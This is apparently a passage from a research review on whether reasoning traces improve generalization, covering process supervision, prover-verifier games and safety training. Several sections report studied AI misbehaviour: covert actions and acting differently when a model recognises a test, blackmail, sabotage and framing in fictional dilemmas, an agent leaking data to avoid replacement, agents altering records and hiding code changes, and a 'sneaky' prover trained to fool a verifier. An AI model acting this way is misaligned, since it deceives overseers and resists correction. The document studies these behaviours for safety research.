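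A direct test would be to train a model on swapped logs for short mazes and test it on longer ones. If the model eventually needs written intermediate results to find a path, swapped logs should stop helping as the mazes grow. Valmeekam and colleagues report their length test only for correct logs.

### New combinations of familiar steps

On tasks that build one result on another, training with written steps usually generalizes much better than training on answers alone. In *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the two on three such tasks: counting the ways to climb to a position when some positions are forbidden, finding the length of the longest rising subsequence in a list of numbers, and recovering equations from observed values and then using them to calculate a new value. They tested the third task under two shifts.

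| Task | Answers only: familiar / shifted | With steps: familiar / shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Counting paths | 83% / 21% | 100% / 81% |
| Longest rising subsequence | 97% / 14% | 99.5% / 75% |
| Recovering equations, first shift | 39% / 2% | 100% / 96% |
| Recovering equations, second shift | 49% / 13% | 95% / 91% |

The models with steps also had to get intermediate results right, so the comparison, if anything, understates their performance. On the first two tasks, the answer-only models reached only about 30% on shifted problems, even after ten million examples.

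However, the shift in those two tasks was mild. The path counters trained on problems of length 20 and 40 and were tested on length 30, while the subsequence models trained on lists of 4 and 16 numbers and were tested on lists of 10. The answer-only models failed even at lengths between those they had trained on, but the experiment did not test problems longer than any in training.

Wang and colleagues varied the level of detail by randomly deleting steps from the training traces. Models trained on 70% to 100% of the steps generalized better than those trained on 30% to 50%. They conclude that finer steps improve generalization. But a trace with random gaps is different from a complete, coarser trace, and the results from the maze models with partly swapped logs suggest that inconsistency can do harm by itself. A cleaner test would merge neighbouring steps in the same way throughout the training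 data.

The layout of a trace can matter as much as its content. In the equation task, each step normally repeated the information it needed. Without the repetition, accuracy under the first shift fell from 94.7% to 12.6%, and accuracy on the training problems fell from 97.4% to 43.6%. The model had trouble learning the task at all when the relevant facts were far back in the text.

Questions that combine two facts are the simplest example of how a written step can help. Suppose a model has learned that Ada's teacher is Ben and that Ben was born in Oslo, and is asked where Ada's teacher was born. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) taught small models many invented facts of this kind, but kept 5% of the facts out of all two-step training questions. Models trained to give only the final answer could not combine these held-out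 facts, while models trained to write the linking name first, "Ben" in this example, did so almost perfectly. After writing "Ben", the model only has to recall where Ben was born, which it has already learned.

The benefit depends on what training leaves out. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) describes experiments that removed particular parts of two-step questions from training. Without written steps, models generalized only to omitted questions whose parts all appeared in other two-step training questions. With written steps, they always handled new pairings of the intermediate name and the requested attribute, but never questions that began with a person who had not begun a two-step question in training. For other omissions, some training runs succeeded and others failed with no clear pattern. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, most people probably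 still appeared in other two-step questions through their remaining facts, which would make the step easier to write.

The failure to generalize without written steps may not be permanent. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) attributes it to a mismatch between where the network combines facts and how it encounters the held-out facts in training. The researchers change only the training data and examine which changes coincide with successful generalization.

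Training on correct examples may also not be enough for a model to handle deeper combinations. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on written solutions that applied three string operations in a row. The model was right 4.8% of the time on new combinations of four operations. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final string raised this to 14.8% when the model practised single operations, and to 42.6% when it practised three at a time. The two reinforcement-learning runs were equally long, so the difference between them reflects what the model practised. The 4.8% model had no extra training, so comparing it with the other two is less fair.

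### When writing out the steps hurts

Writing out steps can also make a model worse on longer problems. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, generated over 23 million statements in propositional logic, with proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. They fine-tuned pretrained models to decide whether a statement is true, either directly or after writing the proof. They trained the models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

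Each family of statements has a breadth, the number of different statements of a given size it contains, and a depth, the number of steps its proofs take. On the two broad families, models that wrote proofs usually did better than models that answered directly, especially when the models were large, but they did worse on the two narrow families. The gap reached 50 percentage points for a model with seven billion parameters on the deepest family, which concerns fitting pigeons into too few holes.

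The models that wrote proofs made fewer ordinary mistakes, but on deep problems they often kept writing and never gave an answer. Narrow families may also have an easier way to get the answer. In one of them, the question amounts to whether a given proposition appears in a list, so a model can answer it without the proof. As in iGSM, a right answer did not guarantee a valid trace.

To study the tradeoff in a simpler setting, Tong and colleagues trained one-layer networks to tell whether two symbols lie on the same chain. The network with a trace first listed all the symbols on the second symbol's chain. As the number of chains grew, the network without a trace generalized worse to distant pairs, while the one with a trace was unaffected. But longer chains made the trace longer, which made it harder to detect whether the first symbol was in it.

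Their analysis gives a rough limit. The trained network averages over everything in a trace of length $L$, so a repeated symbol changes the average only slightly. If random lists of $H$ numbers represent the symbols, and are drawn afresh for every example, then

$$\text{accuracy}\;\le\;\frac12\left(1+\frac{\sqrt{H}}{\sqrt2\,L}\right).$$

With $H=1{,}024$ and $L=100$, the limit is about 61%. Doubling the length to 200 lowers it to about 56%, and the network would need four times as many numbers per symbol to get back to 61%. Real networks can exceed this limit because they see the same symbols repeatedly, but the predicted relation between width and length matched the experiments. Without a trace, the chain length a network could learn grew in proportion to its width, so doubling the length required only twice the width.

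This calculation applies to the one-layer networks. Tong and colleagues do not claim it caused the failures on logic proofs, where the more visible problem was that models did not stop. Those models were also trained on fixed proofs through supervised fine-tuning, whereas a model that shapes its own traces through reinforcement learning might learn to keep them shorter.

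## Training pretrained models to reason readably

A pretrained model can learn to write its reasoning in several styles, so researchers can compare how much each style helps the model and how easily people can follow it.

### The most useful traces were the hardest to read

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with one to eight billion parameters, on questions about overlapping dates. A typical question asks which position a politician held while serving in the European Parliament, and comes with a list of dated facts that includes the answer.

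The researchers compared four kinds of reasoning trace. The first kind came from DeepSeek's R1 model. GPT-4o-mini rewrote these traces to produce the second and third kinds, which were summaries of under 100 words and explanations after the fact. The fourth kind, verified traces, came from a program using a template that names the relation between the dates and quotes the relevant fact. One hundred people then rated the traces from 1 to 5, with 25 people rating each kind.

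| Training traces | Accuracy after training | "I could follow each step" | "Helped me understand why" | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 traces | Highest in three of four models | 3.46 | 3.31 | 4.65 |
| Summaries | Usually in between | 4.54 | 4.53 | 2.87 |
| Explanations | Usually in between | 4.28 | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| Verified traces | Among the lowest | 4.84 | 4.86 | 2.31 |

The companion paper, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), gives exact accuracies for verified traces and two controls. One control had no traces, and the other had traces that named the wrong relation and quoted the wrong fact, followed by the right answer.

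| Model | No trace | Verified traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |

Training on verified traces therefore gave lower accuracy on this task than even training without traces. Verified traces gave the highest accuracy on real search-engine questions, while training without traces gave the highest accuracy on simple invented stories. The wrong traces did little harm in most of these comparisons, much like the swapped maze logs of Valmeekam and colleagues.

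Length could explain why R1 traces were the most useful. For the question about the politician, the R1 trace has about 320 words and the verified trace about 40. Longer traces give the model more text to learn from and more tokens to compute with before it answers. The wrong traces were also short, and they and the verified traces ranked lowest in the four-model comparison.

But the traces also differ in content. The R1 trace compares the dates of each position with the politician's term in parliament and rejects those that don't overlap. The verified trace goes straight to the right fact. People may find it easy to follow because it leaves out the search, which could be the part the model needs to learn. One useful control would be a program-written trace that checks every fact in turn and is as long as R1's. Another would be to give every model the same total amount of training text.

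These experiments compared readability with accuracy on test questions from the same datasets as the training questions, so the results can't show which kind of trace generalizes best out of distribution.

### A game that rewards checkable solutions

A developer can reward a model for solutions that another model can check, instead of supplying readable examples. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this with OpenAI models and school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024).

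A large model, the *prover*, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the *verifier*, scores how convincing they are. Depending on its instructions, the prover tries to get the verifier to accept either correct solutions (the helpful role) or wrong ones (the sneaky role). The sneaky role gives the verifier practice in spotting plausible mistakes.

Let $V'$ be a solution's score minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role (the average includes the attempt itself). The prover's reward is

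$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution suits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A helpful solution that scores 0.8 above average earns 0.8 if it is correct and −0.8 if it is wrong. The signs are reversed for a sneaky solution. A solution with a below-average score earns −1 even if it is correct, so a correct solution must also be convincing to earn a positive reward.

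In each round of training, the verifier first learns to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trains against this verifier. Both models start each round from their original weights, so the rounds differ only in the solutions the verifier learns from.

Kirchner and colleagues compared the result with a prover rewarded only for correct answers. That prover became the most accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution were slower and less accurate with its solutions than with the original model's.

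The helpful prover was much more accurate than the original model, and the contractors could judge its solutions about as well as the original model's. It was still less accurate than the prover trained for correctness alone, a loss the researchers call a *legibility tax*. They note that the experiment may overstate this tax because the prover had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text. A second model could instead rewrite an unreadable solution as a readable one, but a person would then be reading a text that did not produce the answer.

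The human test was fairly large, with about 16,000 judgments from 71 contractors. It measured whether people could spot errors, which matters more for oversight than whether they liked the style. But the sneaky prover also learned to make subtler mistakes. In a smaller pilot study, contractors got worse at catching them over the rounds, although the researchers warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

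If helpful and sneaky solutions differ in style, the verifier can also learn to recognize the style instead of checking the mathematics. By the end of the first round, a very small classifier could tell the two kinds of solution apart almost perfectly, but in the last round it did little better than chance. With an alternative reward that put correctness before persuasiveness, the styles remained easy to tell apart, and the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool.

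The verifier's size relative to the prover also mattered. The game worked when the verifier used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover. When it used only a ten-thousandth as much, training became unstable. When the two were equally large, the prover stayed accurate but its solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the method for only one size, so better settings might widen this range.

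To test some of the verifier's generalization, the researchers trained new sneaky provers with different rewards. Later verifiers generally took longer to fool. But the study did not test whether the helpful prover would be more accurate or more readable on unfamiliar kinds of problem, which is the main question here. It used one set of fairly easy problems with known answers.

### Rewarding one language or a well-formed argument

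DeepSeek used a much simpler reward when it trained R1 in 2025. An earlier model, R1-Zero, often mixed languages in a single trace, so DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. If a question is in English and 180 of the trace's 200 words are English, the trace earns 0.9. In DeepSeek's test on a seven-billion-parameter model, the reward kept the language stable. Accuracy stayed about the same on mathematics and fell slightly on coding.

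That loss in performance is small, but the reward is easy to satisfy, since a confused trace gets full marks if it is in English. The result therefore covers only one aspect of readability. DeepSeek measured the loss on standard benchmarks, which don't show how the reward affects performance on unfamiliar problems.

Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, reward the structure of an argument. Their classifier labels each sentence with its role, such as a claim, evidence, a hedge or a check on the model's own progress. A sentence scores well if it has one clear role or an approved combination of roles. The order of sentences also matters. Moving from evidence to a claim counts as a good transition, and moving from one hedge to another counts as a bad one. If $V$ is the average sentence score, the total is

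$$S=0.7\,V+0.3\times\frac12\left(\frac{N_{\text{good}}-N_{\text{bad}}}{N_{\text{all}}}+1\right).$$

Suppose $V$ is 0.8 and a trace has five good transitions, one bad one and four that count as neutral. Its score is then $0.56+0.3\times0.7=0.77$.

When Kim and Yang rewarded the structure score alone, the model wrote a single claim with hardly any evidence. When they also rewarded length, it wrote well-structured arguments that were irrelevant to the question. They therefore gave a correct answer a reward of 2 and added the structure score and a length reward. The length reward soon levels off, from 0.5 for five sentences to 0.89 for thirty.

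The control model received the same rewards for correctness and length, but none for structure. This is a better comparison than the one between R1 traces and verified traces, because the shared length reward is meant to keep length similar while the structure of the text changes. Both models learned from school mathematics, and the out-of-distribution test was ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

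| Training reward | School mathematics | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74.8% | 55.8% |
| Correctness and length | 77.9% | 57.9% |
| Correctness, length and structure | 84.7% | 59.9% |

The structure reward added 6.8 points on familiar problems and 2.0 on the science questions. The gain on the science questions is only about 23 of 1,172 questions, so chance could explain much of it. It is also smaller than the gain on familiar problems, so it gives no reason to think the model became more robust as well as more accurate.

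The way Kim and Yang chose transitions weakens the result further. They tried many lists of good and bad transitions and kept the one that best matched the accuracy of seven other models on 39 benchmarks, including both tests in the table. They also did not ask people to read the new traces, and penalizing hedges might make a trace sound more confident without making it easier to check.

### Reasoning from written rules

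In safety training, a model that learns only which requests to refuse may rely on suspicious words. Readable reasoning is meant to teach it the rule behind a refusal, which it might then apply to requests that look nothing like its training examples.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught written safety rules to its o-series reasoning models. The training has four steps:

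1. A reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant rules. It writes a trace that discusses the rules, then an answer.
2. A judge model, which also has the rules, reads the traces and answers and removes poor examples.
3. OpenAI deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes a model on the requests, traces and answers. The model now has to recall the rules by itself.
4. In reinforcement learning, the judge scores new answers against the rules. At this step it does not see the traces.

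*On Deliberative Alignment*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account of the two training stages. Fine-tuning teaches the model the rules and how to reason about them, and reinforcement learning then improves how it uses its reasoning trace. The process needs no human-written answers. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, compares the reinforcement learning stage to ordinary training from human feedback, with an AI system replacing the human raters.

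OpenAI hides the trace in the last step because rewarding reassuring thoughts could teach a model to write them while doing something else. As a result, only fine-tuning ties the trace to the rules, and reinforcement learning can then change how the model reasons without penalty. Sullivan and Koller's theorem on language drift describes this situation.

OpenAI tested whether a model would apply its safety rules in new languages and encodings. It trained one version with safety examples only in unencoded English, then gave it harmful requests in other languages and in codes that disguise the text. This version did about as well as one trained with examples in those languages and codes. The model must already have been able to read them, so the test showed that safety training extended to skills learned in pretraining, but not that reasoning about the rules was the reason.

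Testing that explanation requires a comparison with training that leaves the reasoning out. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) reports that training a model directly to refuse led it to rely on superficial shortcuts, while training it to reason from guidelines significantly improved its resistance to unfamiliar attacks. The attacks were attempts to get harmful answers from a chat model, which is a narrower kind of shift than moving from conversation to independent action.

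Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested that larger shift in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They fine-tuned two Qwen models on short conversations with reasoning about written principles, which corresponds to OpenAI's fine-tuning step without the reinforcement learning. They then placed each model in a simulated company as an email agent. The agent discovers that another system may replace it and can prevent this by causing harm, for example by leaking company data. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 48% in Qwen2.5 and from 54% to 14% in Qwen3.

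Training on the reasoning examples therefore generalized to some extent, but far better in one model than in the other. Qwen3 had learned to write long reasoning traces before this training, which may have helped. The result also depends on the model that writes the examples. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studies versions of the method in which a stronger model teaches a weaker one, and finds fewer harmful responses when the teacher is larger. It attributes the unsafe behaviour that remains to the weaker model's original training.

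### Covert behaviour and models that recognize tests

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, used deliberative alignment to reduce *covert actions*. A model acts covertly when it deliberately withholds or distorts information, for example by hiding that it broke a rule. The researchers wrote principles against such behaviour, trained two OpenAI models to reason about those principles, and tested the models in 26 kinds of environment not used in training.

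| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

This directly tests generalization, and the reductions are about thirtyfold. The researchers still found rare but serious failures, and the trained models' traces mentioned more often that the situation might be a test. Editing the traces to strengthen or remove such thoughts changed the rate of covert actions, which was lower when the models thought they were being tested.

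Recognizing tests probably can't explain the whole reduction. If o3 recognizes 80% of tests and never acts covertly in those, an overall rate of 0.4% implies a rate of 2% in the rest, still well below the original 13%. For the rate in unrecognized tests to have stayed at 13%, o3 would have to recognize about 97% of tests. But this calculation assumes that the unrecognized tests are otherwise like the recognized ones. A model may more easily recognize the environments where it would be most likely to act covertly, and real use may contain fewer signs of a test than any environment in the study.

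The researchers could detect this problem only because the traces were readable. But a trace may omit things that affect the action, so they could not confirm that a model was unaware of the test just because its trace didn't mention it.

### Learning the reasons or learning the behaviour

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, compared training on good behaviour with training on the reasons for it. In fictional tests, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers created thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses in which an AI refuses to do harm.

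For another training set, they added instructions to the prompt to encourage thoughtful responses, then removed the instructions before training. This set also included only responses with the right action, but they more often discussed the model's values and obligations.

| Added training examples | Amount of text | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Right action in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
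| Right action with reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The second and third rows come close to a matched comparison, because their dilemmas and chosen actions are of the same kind. Results were similar when every training set had 8,000 examples. But instructions to be honest and cautious may change a response's tone and detail as well as its reasons. A closer control would keep the length and tone but replace the reasons with irrelevant ones.

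The last row is the strongest evidence of generalization, because the model was trained to advise users facing dilemmas but tested on dilemmas in which it had to act itself. Training on advice also gave the best overall result on a broader automated assessment. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests can hide misbehavior that persists in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such dilemmas and reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations very different from them it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

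In the last step of generating the examples, Claude compared each response with Anthropic's written principles and rewrote it to fit them better. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19% instead of about 1%. The unrevised responses also contained advice about ethical dilemmas and explanations for it, so the quality of the explanations, or their agreement with the principles, seems to have mattered most.

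Kutasov and colleagues put the reasons in explanations addressed to users and turned off the separate reasoning trace in these training examples. Their results therefore support teaching models reasons, but they don't show that a readable trace improves generalization. The low rates also don't cover every situation, and a 2026 follow-up published by Anthropic found agents in new simulated workplaces that altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.

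### Teaching the principles before the examples

Li and colleagues introduced the explanation earlier, by training models before fine-tuning on invented documents that discuss the principles and the reasons for them. They call this stage *midtraining*. In a simple test, they fine-tuned two models on identical cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One model had already been trained on documents that explained these preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by loyalty to American culture. After fine-tuning, the model trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics.

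In the email agent test, midtraining and fine-tuning together reduced harmful actions to 5% in Qwen2.5 and 7% in Qwen3, compared with 48% and 14% for fine-tuning on reasoning traces alone. The combination beat fine-tuning on traces alone even when its fine-tuning examples had no traces. Models can therefore learn principles that generalize without direct training on reasoning traces. With much more fine-tuning data, though, Qwen3 did about as well when fine-tuned on traces alone.

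Li and colleagues also compared bare rules with rules that included explanations. To control for length, they tested a third set with more detail but no explanations, expanded to the same length as the explained rules. Both expanded sets reduced harmful actions, but explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations. Explanations may therefore help partly by describing the rules more fully and partly by making them harder to reinterpret in this way.

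According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter*, the study covered only one kind of harmful behaviour and did not test midtraining under reinforcement learning. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) investigated both limitations in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented setting where models choose ships for trading voyages and can either follow a charter of rules or maximize profit.

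The researchers midtrained one model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 choices that satisfied both aims. When the aims later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with choices that favoured profit reduced this to 13%. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

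In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples all followed the charter but demonstrated only five of its seven rules. Midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in a GLM model and from 26% to 37% in a Gemma model. Documents that described those two rules without showing anyone follow them still helped, but much less.

Reinforcement learning also had different effects in different studies. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of training on documents about Claude's principles persisted through reinforcement learning, and that further training improved the model. Baines and colleagues found that a model without reasoning traces improved at following the charter by only 8 points under reinforcement learning, compared with 34 under fine-tuning. The results probably differed because Anthropic's training tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, which agrees with the principles,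 while the shipping task rewarded choices that a profit motive could explain equally well. A model could therefore earn the full reward on the shipping task without caring about the charter.

When Baines and colleagues let a model write a trace, it often discussed the charter's rules, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in midtraining, and then chose the more profitable ship anyway. Someone who checked only whether these traces mentioned the rules would have approved them.

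## Process supervision compared with outcome supervision

Process supervision scores each step of a trace, which is a stricter test than checking whether the trace mentions the right rules. A second model, known as a *process reward model* or step-level reward model, usually supplies the scores. We call it a *step judge*, and we call the model that writes the solutions the *solver*. An *outcome judge* learns only from whether final answers are right.

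### How a step judge works

Suppose a teacher buys 5 boxes of 8 pencils, keeps 12 pencils and divides the rest equally among 4 pupils. Each pupil gets 7. A solver writes:

1. 5 × 8 = 40 pencils in total.
2. 40 − 12 = 32 pencils to share.
3. 32 ÷ 4 = 7 pencils each.

Step 2 should give 28, and 32 ÷ 4 is 8. The two errors cancel, so the answer is right. Outcome supervision gives this solution full reward, which makes the solver more likely to repeat both mistakes. Process supervision marks step 2 as wrong.

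To build a step judge, researchers collect many solutions from a solver and ask people to find the first wrong step in each. They then train a language model to predict, after each step, whether that step is correct. A good judge might give the three steps above probabilities of 0.98, 0.10 and 0.20. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies these probabilities to estimate the chance that every step is correct, which here is 0.02. A sound solution with probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97 would score 0.90.

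The simplest use of these scores is to rank solutions, which leaves the solver unchanged. The solver writes, say, 100 solutions to a problem, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

In reinforcement learning, the judge's scores are used to train the solver. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had the solver propose 96 versions of the next step, kept the one the judge scored highest, and repeated this until the solution was complete. They then fine-tuned the solver on these solutions. A solver trained against a fixed judge can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is why prover-verifier games keep retraining the verifier.

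### The first comparisons on mathematics

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind studied a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Besides wrong answers, they measured *trace error*, the share of right answers for which human raters found at least one wrong step in the reasoning.

| Solver's training | How it chose among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
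| Reinforcement learning on answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on answers only | Outcome judge | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | Outcome judge | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | Step judge | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning with an outcome judge | Outcome judge | 12.7% | 3.4% |
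| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning with a step judge | Step judge | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on answers alone produced almost as many right answers as training on human solutions, but far more of those right answers came with wrong steps. In one of these solutions, the multiplication was correct but the explanation included the statement "there are 2 days in a day".

The model with the lowest error rates used an outcome judge, so these results don't show that step labels are necessary. The last four rows also can't be ranked by trace error, because raters checked 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 3.4% trace error rate would be 0% if an error counted only when both raters found it, and 6.8% if one rater was enough.

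The outcome judge did well because it had learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. If the reward were user satisfaction, for example, a model could raise it by manipulating the user.

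The solvers were also tested out of distribution, on pre-algebra problems from the MATH dataset. Six combinations of training and selection got between 63.2% and 67.7% of the answers wrong, with no clear pattern by type of supervision. On 633 problems, a spread of that size could be due to chance. The detailed results leave out trace error and the solver trained by reinforcement learning with the step judge, so they can't show whether step feedback keeps a solver's reasoning valid on unfamiliar problems.

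Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used a stronger model, GPT-4, and about 800,000 human step labels. On 500 problems from MATH, ranking solutions with the step judge solved 78.2%, while ranking with the outcome judge did only slightly better than a majority vote. The two judges were trained on different solutions, so the researchers also trained smaller judges on identical solutions, using labels from the large step judge. Step labels again gave better results, by a margin that was small with little data and grew with more. This may explain why Uesato and colleagues saw hardly any difference.

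Another test used recent American AP exams, which cover first-year university material, and AMC exams, which are mathematics competitions. The models could not have seen these exams in training.

| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | Outcome judge | Step judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
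| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

(The paper's text gives 224 questions, but its table adds up to 234. The rows also imply 63.5% for the outcome judge instead of 63.8%. Neither discrepancy affects the result.)

The step judge came first on every exam, including two in sciences that its training problems did not cover. The outcome judge did worse than a simple vote on all three AP exams. This is good evidence that step labels helped the judge generalize, although Lightman and colleagues describe the shift as modest. The results don't show whether step labels help the solver generalize, because the same solver wrote all the solutions and nobody trained it on the judges' feedback.

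### Step judges outside mathematics

Later tests on more subjects were less favourable to process supervision. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared judges that score a solution directly with judges that first write out a check of it. Among the direct judges, the step judge beat the outcome judge on mathematics with human step labels, as in the study by Lightman and colleagues, but the two were about equal on questions from 14 subjects, including law and history. Among the judges that write out a check, the outcome judge was clearly better.

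The researchers then tested the same judges on graduate-level science, medical and legal questions from datasets not used in training. The outcome judge that writes out a check did best on the science questions. On medicine and law, it beat the corresponding step judge on solutions from one solver and roughly matched it on solutions from another.

According to Lee and colleagues, a step judge has more chances to make a mistake in a long solution. If it wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently of each other, it accepts 82% of flawless ten-step solutions but only 36% of flawless fifty-step ones. They add that a step judge learns to treat every step after the first mistake as wrong, so it tends to reject solutions in which an error is later corrected.

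However, the test counts a judgment as right only if it matches whether the final answer is correct. Of the mathematics solutions with human step labels, 15.3% had a wrong step but a right answer. Some of these solutions recover from the error, but the group also includes solutions like the one about pencils. The test penalizes a judge for rejecting solutions of that kind, even though process supervision is meant to reject them.

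Poor labels may also explain part of the result. For the 14 subjects, a language model rather than people labelled the steps. Filtering out inconsistent examples removed mostly long solutions and left the writing step judge with 94,156 training examples, compared with 171,780 for the writing outcome judge. The comparison may therefore reflect the quality of the model-generated step labels more than the effect of checking steps.

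*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) finds a similar weakness on formal planning problems. Step judges trained without planning data did much worse on these problems, and some accepted most of the solutions. Adding planning data to their training improved their judgments on mathematics and other kinds of reasoning too. Training on more varied labelled steps may therefore help a judge generalize.

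The four-billion-parameter step judge in *GPRM* (2026) scored 0.71 on mathematics but 0.58 on graduate-level science. A judge with 340 billion parameters scored only 0.57 on the same science questions, so the smaller judge's lower science score may reflect how hard those questions are to judge rather than a problem with step-level judging.

### Are step labels necessary in principle?

With outcome labels alone, training has to work out which steps deserve the credit. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this costs less than many researchers had assumed. In their setting, each of the $H$ steps in an attempt has a hidden reward, and the data show only the total. A regression looks for step rewards $\hat r$ that reproduce the totals. If $J(\pi)$ is the true expected reward of a solver $\pi$ and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the estimate, then with probability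 at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of scored attempts and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions in the regression. Doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many attempts for the same guarantee. This growth is polynomial, whereas earlier analyses suggested that it could be exponential. The proof relies on different attempts passing through the same situation. If two attempts differ only before that point, the difference between their total rewards comes from the earlier steps.

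The *coverage* term $C(\pi)$ contains the main assumption:

$$C(\pi)=\max_{h,\,s,\,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)}{d^{\text{data}}(s_h,a_h)}.$$

The fraction compares how often $\pi$ takes step $a$ in situation $s$ with how often the solver that produced the data did. If $\pi$ takes some step 20 times as often, $C$ is at least 20. If $\pi$ takes a step that never occurs in the data, $C$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. A shift can easily make $C$ infinite, because unfamiliar problems lead to situations that the data don't contain. Standard guarantees for process supervision also need coverage, so step labels don't remove this requirement.

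Coverage is especially hard to achieve for language models. The situation includes all the text so far, so two attempts rarely reach the same situation. Jia and colleagues note that coverage then has to hold for whole attempts. If a new solver makes each of the 100 tokens in a trace 1.1 times as likely as before, the whole trace becomes about 13,800 times as likely.

The theorem also assumes that the observed total is the sum of the hidden step rewards. If each valid step were worth a third of a point, the pencil solution would total one third, and a regression could use that total as evidence of an error somewhere in the solution. But a check of the final answer gives the solution one point, so the theorem doesn't imply that answer checks teach a solver to write valid steps.

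Researchers can also get step rewards without human labels by estimating each step's *advantage*, which is how much the step changes the expected outcome. They estimate it by letting a solver finish the problem many times. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding steps by their advantage preserves the best solver, while rewarding them by the expected outcome after the step can favour a worse one. But advantage doesn't measure whether a step is valid either. If a solver that has written "32" usually still ends with 7, step 2 gets little or no penalty.

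### Judges that learn to check steps from outcomes

Uesato and colleagues' outcome judge learned to check steps as a side effect. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) produce this effect deliberately in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. Their judge writes its reasoning, labels each step, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict is right, regardless of the step labels.

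This training used only 3,200 labelled solutions and raised a four-billion-parameter model's score for finding the first wrong step in mathematics solutions from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. GPT-5.4, prompted to do the same task, scored 79.4. The improvement depended on the model writing out its reasoning. In another version of the model, the score rose by 13.9 points in the first round of training with written reasoning and by 0.7 without it.

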